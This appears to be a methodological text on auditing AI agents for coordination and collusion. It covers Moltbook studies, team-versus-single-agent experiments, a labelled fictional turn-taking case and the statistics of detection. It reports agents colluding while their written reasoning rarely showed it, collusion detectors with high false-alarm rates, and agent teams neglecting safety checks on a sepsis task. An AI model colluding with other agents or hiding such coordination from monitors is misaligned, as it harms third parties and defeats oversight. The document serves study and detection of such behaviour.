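On a public network, an auditor may not know whether an agent or a person decided what to post. Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and soon drew attention because its agents seemed to be founding a religion and inventing a secret language. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents the site claimed. A security flaw also let people post as any agent.

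Li tried to use timing to distinguish autonomous agents from human-influenced ones. Many of the agents run on a schedule, typically at intervals of four hours or more, while a person can prompt an agent at any time. For each agent with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their mean. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, and one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours scores 1.3. Li classified the 15.3% of agents that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced.

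An autonomous agent can easily fail this test. If it wakes on schedule but posts with probability p each time it wakes, its expected score is √(1 − p), so it has to post on more than 75% of wake-ups to score below 0.5. A single long interruption can also raise the score. Ten gaps of 4 hours and one of 44 hours give a score of about 1.5, which would count as human-influenced.

Li's main check on the method used a shutdown of Moltbook, which the paper says lasted 44 hours. Owners had to reconnect their agents afterwards. Li reports that 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, and concludes that human-influenced agents returned first. But elsewhere the paper explains a high share of autonomous agents over the next three days by saying that autonomous agents returned first. Li also had no agents whose posts were known to be autonomous or human-prompted, and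 signs of human involvement in the text of posts were unrelated to timing.

None of the six viral topics that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. This is weak evidence of human origin, because Li could classify only four of the originators by their timing. Four agents picked at random from all those Li classified would include no autonomous agents 51% of the time.

The evidence that certain accounts were connected is stronger. Four accounts wrote about 32% of the comments in the first part of the data, nearly all on one day. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, although they took about 12 minutes on average to respond to a new post. If two accounts responded independently, with exponentially distributed delays averaging 12 minutes, the median gap would be 12 × ln 2, or about 8 minutes.

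Li attributes the pattern to one person running a script, but acknowledges that this doesn't fit well with the four accounts' comments being more varied than usual. Separate programs that checked for new posts on the same schedule could also produce short gaps. If one script did control all four accounts, it was a common cause of their behaviour, and no account needed to react to another.

*Agents in the Wild* (2026) found at least one "coordination signal" in 13.7% of 27,270 Moltbook agents. The signals included duplicate posts, similar names, correlated timing and agents replying to themselves. In the largest case, 136 accounts posted the same command for creating a cryptocurrency token 2,411 times. Identical text is weak evidence of coordination here because a command usually has to follow a fixed format, and many owners or agents could have been following the same instructions.

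*MoltGraph* (2026) found that 98.33% of the coordination episodes it identified on Moltbook lasted less than a day. Such short bursts could come from a script or from many agents reacting to the same popular post. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), human owners use configuration files to shape what their agents believe and discuss, and people bypassed the site's checks to run spam campaigns. Even an agent with perfectly regular timing may therefore be carrying out a person's plan. To attribute the coordination to the agents, researchers would need the owners' instructions and logs of when people intervened.

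### Comparing a team with a single agent

An auditor who can rerun a task can give it to a single agent to see whether dividing the work among several agents changes the result. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight coders running the same model. The coders shared files but couldn't message one another.

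In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients. Even if the program discharged everyone else, the average would be $1,445 per patient, so no program could meet both goals.

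With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, where agents had to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

If an auditor used the single agent's result as the benchmark, many of these teams could count as Δ-collusive on safety. But Srinivasan and colleagues found a different explanation, diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice harmful results and try to fix them. On the sepsis task, which is scored from 0 to 1, single agents did 0.241 better than teams across all models. Controlling for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 0.039, so they accounted for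 84% of it.

That percentage doesn't firmly establish the cause, because the researchers didn't assign the three behaviours at random, and the language model that identified them in the transcripts knew how each run had ended. The researchers got stronger evidence by changing the team. When they made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, the score rose by 0.264. In the news task, the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

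A team differs from a single agent in several ways, so Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, isolated the effect of communication by adding a team whose members couldn't send messages. In one of their four environments, 4 to 16 researchers shared a limited computing budget. Either one agent served all of them or each had their own agent. The table gives the value of the work completed as a share of the best possible result.

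| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that can send messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that can't send messages | 7% | 2% |

With Opus 5, splitting the work among agents that couldn't communicate lowered performance by 57 percentage points, and letting them exchange messages recovered 23 of those points, or about 40%. In a simulated clinic where agents booked urgent appointments, however, Opus 5 teams did worse with messages, succeeding 69.5% of the time compared with 81.0% without them. Agents in teams without messaging could still read shared patient notes, so removing the message channel did not remove every link between them.

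An auditor could use the same design to investigate a pair suspected of collusion. The pair would play once without a private channel and once with one, and then a single agent would make both members' choices. If adding the channel moves the pair's choices most of the way towards the single agent's, the channel lets the two act almost as one. The auditor would still need to check whether the other agents lost anything as a result.

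Agents may also act before they have read a message. In another environment that Paliskara and colleagues tested, agents arranged a group order or booking in which one user had a particular request. The agent that placed the order had been sent the request in 94–99% of completed team runs, but had it in context when placing the order in only 47–67%. Agents with the request in context honoured it 56–68% of the time, compared with 19–36% for those without it.

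To test whether unread messages caused the failures, the researchers reran failed games and stopped agents from placing an order until they had read all their messages. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73.1% of these reruns, but also in 45.5% of reruns with no change, so only the difference of about 28 percentage points can count as an effect of making agents read their messages.

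## Combining the evidence and wording the finding

Suppose two agents, A and B, seem to take turns cleaning the river in Cleanup. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, reported that groups of five people and groups of five trained agents both kept the river clean by taking turns, although they could have divided up the map instead. The human groups succeeded when players could tell one another apart and failed when players were anonymous. Hiding identities should make no difference to people who react only to the water, so the players were probably keeping track of one another. The result doesn't show how they decided whose turn it was.

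A and B may be doing something simpler. In the original game, a new piece of waste appears with probability 0.5 at each step, so 50 pieces take 100 steps on average, with a standard deviation of only 10. If the agents clean whenever about 50 pieces have built up, one of them will set off at nearly regular intervals. After cleaning, that agent heads for the far side of the orchard, where apples have had time to grow, while the other eats its way back towards the river. The agent that didn't clean last time is therefore usually nearer the river and sees the dirty water first.

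### Testing whether A and B take turns

The investigator is testing whether each agent's decision to clean depends on which of them cleaned last, even when the water and the agents' positions are the same. Equal shares of the cleaning wouldn't show this, because A could make ten trips in a row and B the next ten. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) found this problem in a game where agents compete repeatedly for a single prize. Learning agents often scored above 0.9 out of 1 for fairness but alternated less than agents that moved at random. The investigator therefore counts how often a trip to the river by one agent is followed by a trip by the other.

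The investigator also builds two pairs of agents for comparison. In one pair, each agent cleans whenever the water looks dirty and ignores its partner. In the other, each agent cleans only if its partner cleaned last. All results in this section for A and B, and for these two pairs, are fictional.

| Test (fictional results) | A and B | Pair built to ignore each other | Pair built to take turns |
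|---|---|---|---|
| Consecutive trips by different agents | 90% | 87% | 97% |
| Influence of the partner on an agent's next action | 0.09 bits | 0 bits | 0.11 bits |
| Trips that moved to fit a replayed partner | 6% | 5% | 92% |
| Consecutive trips by different agents, with waste appearing twice as fast | 38% | 35% | 95% |

Different agents made 90% of consecutive trips, but the pair built to ignore each other reaches 87% just by reacting to the water. The 90% therefore isn't strong evidence of turn-taking, even though trips in random order would give only about 50%.

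For the replay, the investigator shows A a recording of B from another game, in which B made its trips about 50 steps later. The water changes as it did in the first game. If A were waiting for B to take its turn, A's trips would come later too, but almost none do.

In the last test, waste appears at every step, so the river needs cleaning again after 50 steps, while the agent that cleaned last is still nearby. With A and B, the same agent then usually cleans twice in a row, as also happens with the pair of agents that ignore each other.

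Faster pollution also affects the apples. According to *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021), apples grow back with probability

P × (H_d − F)/(H_d − H_a),

where F is the share of the river that waste covers, growth stops at H_d and reaches its maximum P at H_a. Fewer apples could change where the agents go, so the investigator should keep apple growth at its usual rate during this test. A gentler alternative is to leave the pollution alone and swap the agents' positions just before the river needs cleaning.

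### The result that disagrees

The influence score conflicts with the other three tests. A and B score 0.09 bits, almost as much as the pair built to take turns. A three-to-one majority doesn't settle the conflict, because the influence score covers every step of the game, while the claim concerns only decisions to clean.

Suppose the investigator splits the score and finds that nearly all of A and B's influence occurs when both are heading for the same apple. In the ten steps before a trip to the river, their influence is only 0.01 bits, compared with 0.35 for the pair built to take turns. This would explain the disagreement, but the investigator thought of the split after seeing the results, so the explanation needs testing in new games. If the influence had peaked just before trips to the river, the investigator would have needed to recheck the replay, since A might have been responding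 to something the recording left out.

If the new games confirm the split, the report could read:

> A and B alternated on 90% of consecutive trips to the river. A pair built to ignore each other alternated on 87% (difference 3 percentage points, 95% interval −4 to 10). Alternation fell to 38% when waste appeared twice as fast. We found no sign that either agent took account of whose turn it was. The agents did respond to each other near apples, and each one's cleaning delayed the other's next trip by leaving the water cleaner.

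A finding of "no coordination" would be wrong, because the agents affect each other through the water, much as ants do through their trails. "They took turns" would imply far more than the tests found. The habit of leaving the job to the nearer agent could also be a convention from training. The investigator could examine this by pairing A with agents from other training runs.

### Controls with known answers

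The two built pairs show whether each test can distinguish agents that take turns from agents that don't. A control like this works only if it shares the features that might cause the test to give a wrong result, and a pair that moved at random would lack them.

Mohsin and Rahman applied this principle when they tested collusion detectors on agents that had refused an instruction to collude and on agents that coordinated honestly in private. A second published detector, which they rebuilt, flagged 88% of the colluders, but also 85% of the refusers and 76% of the honest coordinators. It flagged 19% of the agents with no special instructions.

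When a test finds nothing, a control with a known positive answer shows whether the test could have found something. In the shared-storage experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues, pairs of Claude Sonnet 5 agents almost never solved their linked tasks. When the researchers put the missing numbers in the storage beforehand, 48 of 50 pairs succeeded in one laboratory and all 50 in the other. The agents could find and use a partner's number, but in the original runs their partners had rarely saved one.

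Scrambled data can also serve as a control. In *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) analysed logs from a small German wiki that thousands of agents, describing themselves as OpenAI models, had used as a message board. Murtuza counted pairs of edits that different agents made to the same page within a short time, then shuffled the agents' names for comparison. The first version of the analysis discarded all pairs by the same agent before shuffling. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs therefore counted as links between agents, and no shuffle could match that. The p-value was 0.0005, about the lowest that 2,000 shuffles can give. Running the analysis first on logs with the names already scrambled would have given the same p-value and exposed the mistake.

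In the corrected test, 88.6% of pairs were by different agents, significantly fewer than in the shuffled data, because agents tended to make several edits in a row. This doesn't show that the agents worked alone, since about 32% of all edits contained the language they used to pass on answers and status reports.

Murtuza also had to exclude eight busy pages from this test, including the wiki's front page. Keeping them would have raised the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513, mostly because nearly every visitor edits such pages.

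### Testing many pairs

Ten agents form 45 pairs. If none of them coordinate and the investigator tests each pair at the 5% level, an average of 45 × 0.05 = 2.25 pairs will look linked per run. If the tests were independent, at least one false link would appear in 90% of runs. Testing each pair for influence in both directions at ten time delays requires 900 tests and produces an average of 45 false links.

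The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 45 pairs, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.05/45, or 1/900. Holm's method, which *WingBench* (2026) used for its six tests of design-search methods, is at least as likely as Bonferroni to detect real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

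No result can pass a corrected threshold that is lower than the smallest p-value the test can produce. With m shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1), so passing a threshold of 1/900 requires at least 899 shuffles. The number of runs also limits how small the p-value can be. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026) compared three ways of governing groups of agents, with five runs of each. On several measures, every run under one system scored higher than every run under another. The p-value was still 0.0079, because two of the 252 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five are this extreme. After correction for 15 comparisons, the threshold was 0.0033, which no result from five runs per group could have met. Six runs per group would have made it possible to meet the threshold.

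### How many alarms are right

Suppose 2% of 1,000 runs involve collusion, and a test detects 90% of those but raises a false alarm in 5% of the others.

| | Runs with collusion | Runs without collusion | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 20 | 980 | |
| Alarm on the first test | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Alarm on both tests, with independent errors | 16.2 | 2.45 | 87% |
| Alarm on both tests, when the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 16.2 | 24.5 | 40% |

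Most alarms from the first test are false because runs without coordination are so much more common than runs with it. A second test of the same quality helps greatly if its mistakes are independent of the first test's, but they aren't independent if the same confounder affects both. In Cleanup, a simple shuffle and transfer entropy could both raise an alarm whenever two agents react to the same dirty river. Changing the pollution rate is a better second test because it can fail only for other reasons.

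The 2% is also an assumption. If only 0.2% of runs involve collusion, the first test's alarms are right about 3% of the time, and alarms on which two independent tests agree are right about 39% of the time.

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen colluder a higher score than a randomly chosen non-colluder. As Rose and colleagues point out, the AUROC doesn't show how a detector performs when false alarms must be rare. One detector that Mohsin and Rahman trained had an AUROC of 0.91, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% it caught only 45% of attempts to collude. If 2% of runs involved collusion, about half of its alarms at that rate would be wrong.

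False-alarm rates can also change between tasks. When Mohsin and Rahman moved their strongest detector between committee votes and code reviews, the threshold they had set for 1% false alarms produced 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other.

Rose and colleagues suggest accumulating evidence over many interactions when a single one isn't enough. This works only if the detector's errors vary from one interaction to the next, which they won't if the same confounder is always present.

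### Training runs, advance plans and null results

Playing 1,000 games with A and B gives precise results about that pair, but the pair comes from a single training run. Suppose ten training runs produce seven pairs that behave like A and B, two pairs in which one agent does all the cleaning, and one pair that keeps alternating however fast the waste appears. The last pair may really take turns, and an average over all ten would hide it. But the investigator picked it out because it was unusual, so it needs testing again in new games.

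Many studies neglect this source of uncertainty. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, reviewed 75 papers on cooperative learning agents and found that a third reported no proper measure of uncertainty. They also found that results depended on the choice of test settings. The learning method QMIX did better than VDN on 14 StarCraft maps, but the two performed equally well on a plausible selection of six of those maps.

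Repeated runs with language models may be nearly identical if the models' randomness is set low. *AgentCity* (2026) proposes counting the distinct outcomes in ten runs and flagging an experiment if the median is below three. But it records each outcome only as success or failure, so there can never be more than two distinct outcomes, and the check would flag every experiment. Comparing the agents' full sequences of actions would be more informative. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), a study of how groups of language models come to share opinions, warns that its confidence intervals are probably too narrow because its random seeds are not independent.

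*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a hypothesis that could turn out false, strong baselines, several independent runs, and effect sizes with 95% confidence intervals. Researchers should also decide what counts as one observation. This would be a training run for a claim about a training method, or a game for a claim about one trained pair of agents.

Fixing the analysis in advance matters especially with AI agents, because researchers can so easily try another version of an experiment. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether an initial number pulls a language model's later estimate towards it. Depending on the version, the models showed a strong human-like effect, no effect or the opposite effect. Vaccaro recommends that researchers register the exact prompts, models, exclusion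 rules and statistical tests beforehand, and disclose how many versions they had already tried.

For A and B, the plan should state what counts as a trip to the river and which baseline will be used to decide the question. Riedl got opposite answers from two baselines, so choosing one afterwards can determine the result. The plan should also say how to handle the start of each game, since the river stays clean for the first 50 steps in the version by Guo and colleagues.

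Software can help enforce a plan. The program that ran the experiment in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) would not start unless the protocol exactly matched the registered version. For their follow-up experiments, Abrahamsson and colleagues exchanged digital fingerprints of the plan before collecting data, and of the results before either laboratory saw the other's. Researchers who can't show that their plan came first should label the analysis exploratory, as *WingBench* does.

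Reports should also state which runs the researchers excluded. In one of the laboratories, one agent read another's entry in 7 of 28 valid runs with GPT-5.4 mini (25%). Another 22 runs had failed because of badly formatted replies, so the true rate for all 50 could be anywhere from 14% to 58%.

Small details of a prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. With GPT-6 Astra, agents read each other's entries in all 50 runs when the prompt told them to check their workspace again before submitting. Without that instruction, they did so in 1 of 50 runs, in both laboratories. A finding that these agents "coordinate spontaneously" would be misleading unless it mentioned the instruction.

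A null result needs an effect size too. The interval for A and B runs from −4 to 10 percentage points, so taking turns could still be raising their alternation by as much as 10 points. To claim that any effect is negligible, an investigator should decide beforehand what counts as negligible, perhaps 5 points, and run enough games for the whole interval to fall within that limit. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many games.

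### Choosing the words

| Wording | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Their actions were correlated." | A closer match than in a baseline that keeps each agent's own habits | Whether a shared cause explains the match |
| "They reacted to the same conditions." | Both agents follow the conditions when an experimenter changes them, and neither responds to the other while conditions stay the same | Whether they learned these reactions together |
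| "A influenced B." | B behaves differently when an experimenter forces A's action | Whether the effect passed through the surroundings, and whether their actions fit together |
| "B responded to A." | B behaves differently when A does, while the surroundings stay the same | Whether A also responded to B |
| "They coordinated during the run." | One agent's responses to the other make their actions fit together better | Whether they had a common aim |
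| "They learned to work together." | They do better together than with equally skilled partners from other training runs | Whether they respond to each other during a run |
| "They agreed on a plan." | One proposes it, the other accepts, and they behave differently if the messages never arrive | Whether the plan harmed anyone |
| "They colluded." | Evidence of coordination, harm to others or to the system's purpose compared with a stated baseline, and signs that the agents were pursuing that result | Whether they broke a law |

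For the last row, one useful sign is that the agents find another route to the same harmful result when someone blocks the first. If there is evidence of coordination and harm but no evidence that the harm was their goal, "their coordination harmed C" is more accurate than "they colluded".

The phrase "consistent with collusion" is best avoided unless the same sentence names the innocent explanations that also fit the evidence. Abrahamsson and colleagues set a good example by reporting separately how often one agent read another's entry and how often both solved their tasks. They also state that none of their counts measures whether an agent wrote an entry for another to find.

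### What each level of access allows

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for reporting AI evaluations in which researchers state what access they had to a system and what claim they meant to support. An investigator's access to the system restricts which of the wordings above they can justify.

| Access | Possible tests | Strongest wording they usually support |
|---|---|---|
| Logs only | Shuffles, comparisons under the same recorded conditions, transfer entropy, analysis of timing and messages | "Their actions were correlated." |
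| Logs and reruns | Forced actions, replays, changed surroundings, unfamiliar partners, blocked messages, controls with known answers | Any in the table, if the reruns reproduce the original behaviour |
| Logs, reruns and the model's internals | Influence scores from action probabilities, overwritten beliefs, activation patching, probes | The same wordings, with evidence of what information about a partner an agent used |

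Logs can support a stronger claim if they contain an explicit agreement, or if something changed for some agents and not others. But recorded links between events can still mislead. The wiki's logs link 62 edits by 53 agents to the deletions they reversed, but the same volunteer moderator made all the deletions, so each agent could have been reacting to the moderator independently rather than joining a campaign.

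Finding no incriminating text is weak evidence that agents did not coordinate. In one experiment by Rose and colleagues, agents colluded in 229 episodes, but a language model that read their written justifications and reflections found reasoning about collusion in only two.

Access to an agent's internals is most useful when combined with reruns, because a probe alone can't show whether the agent uses the information it has. Outsiders rarely have this access to commercial models, whose developers don't release the weights.

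An investigator who has only logs should look for cases where the rival explanations happen to predict different actions. In 22 of A and B's 200 pairs of consecutive trips, the agent that had cleaned last was nearer the river when the river next needed cleaning. If that agent cleaned again in 19 of those 22 cases, the logs would count against turn-taking, though less strongly than a rerun in which the investigator chose the agents' positions.
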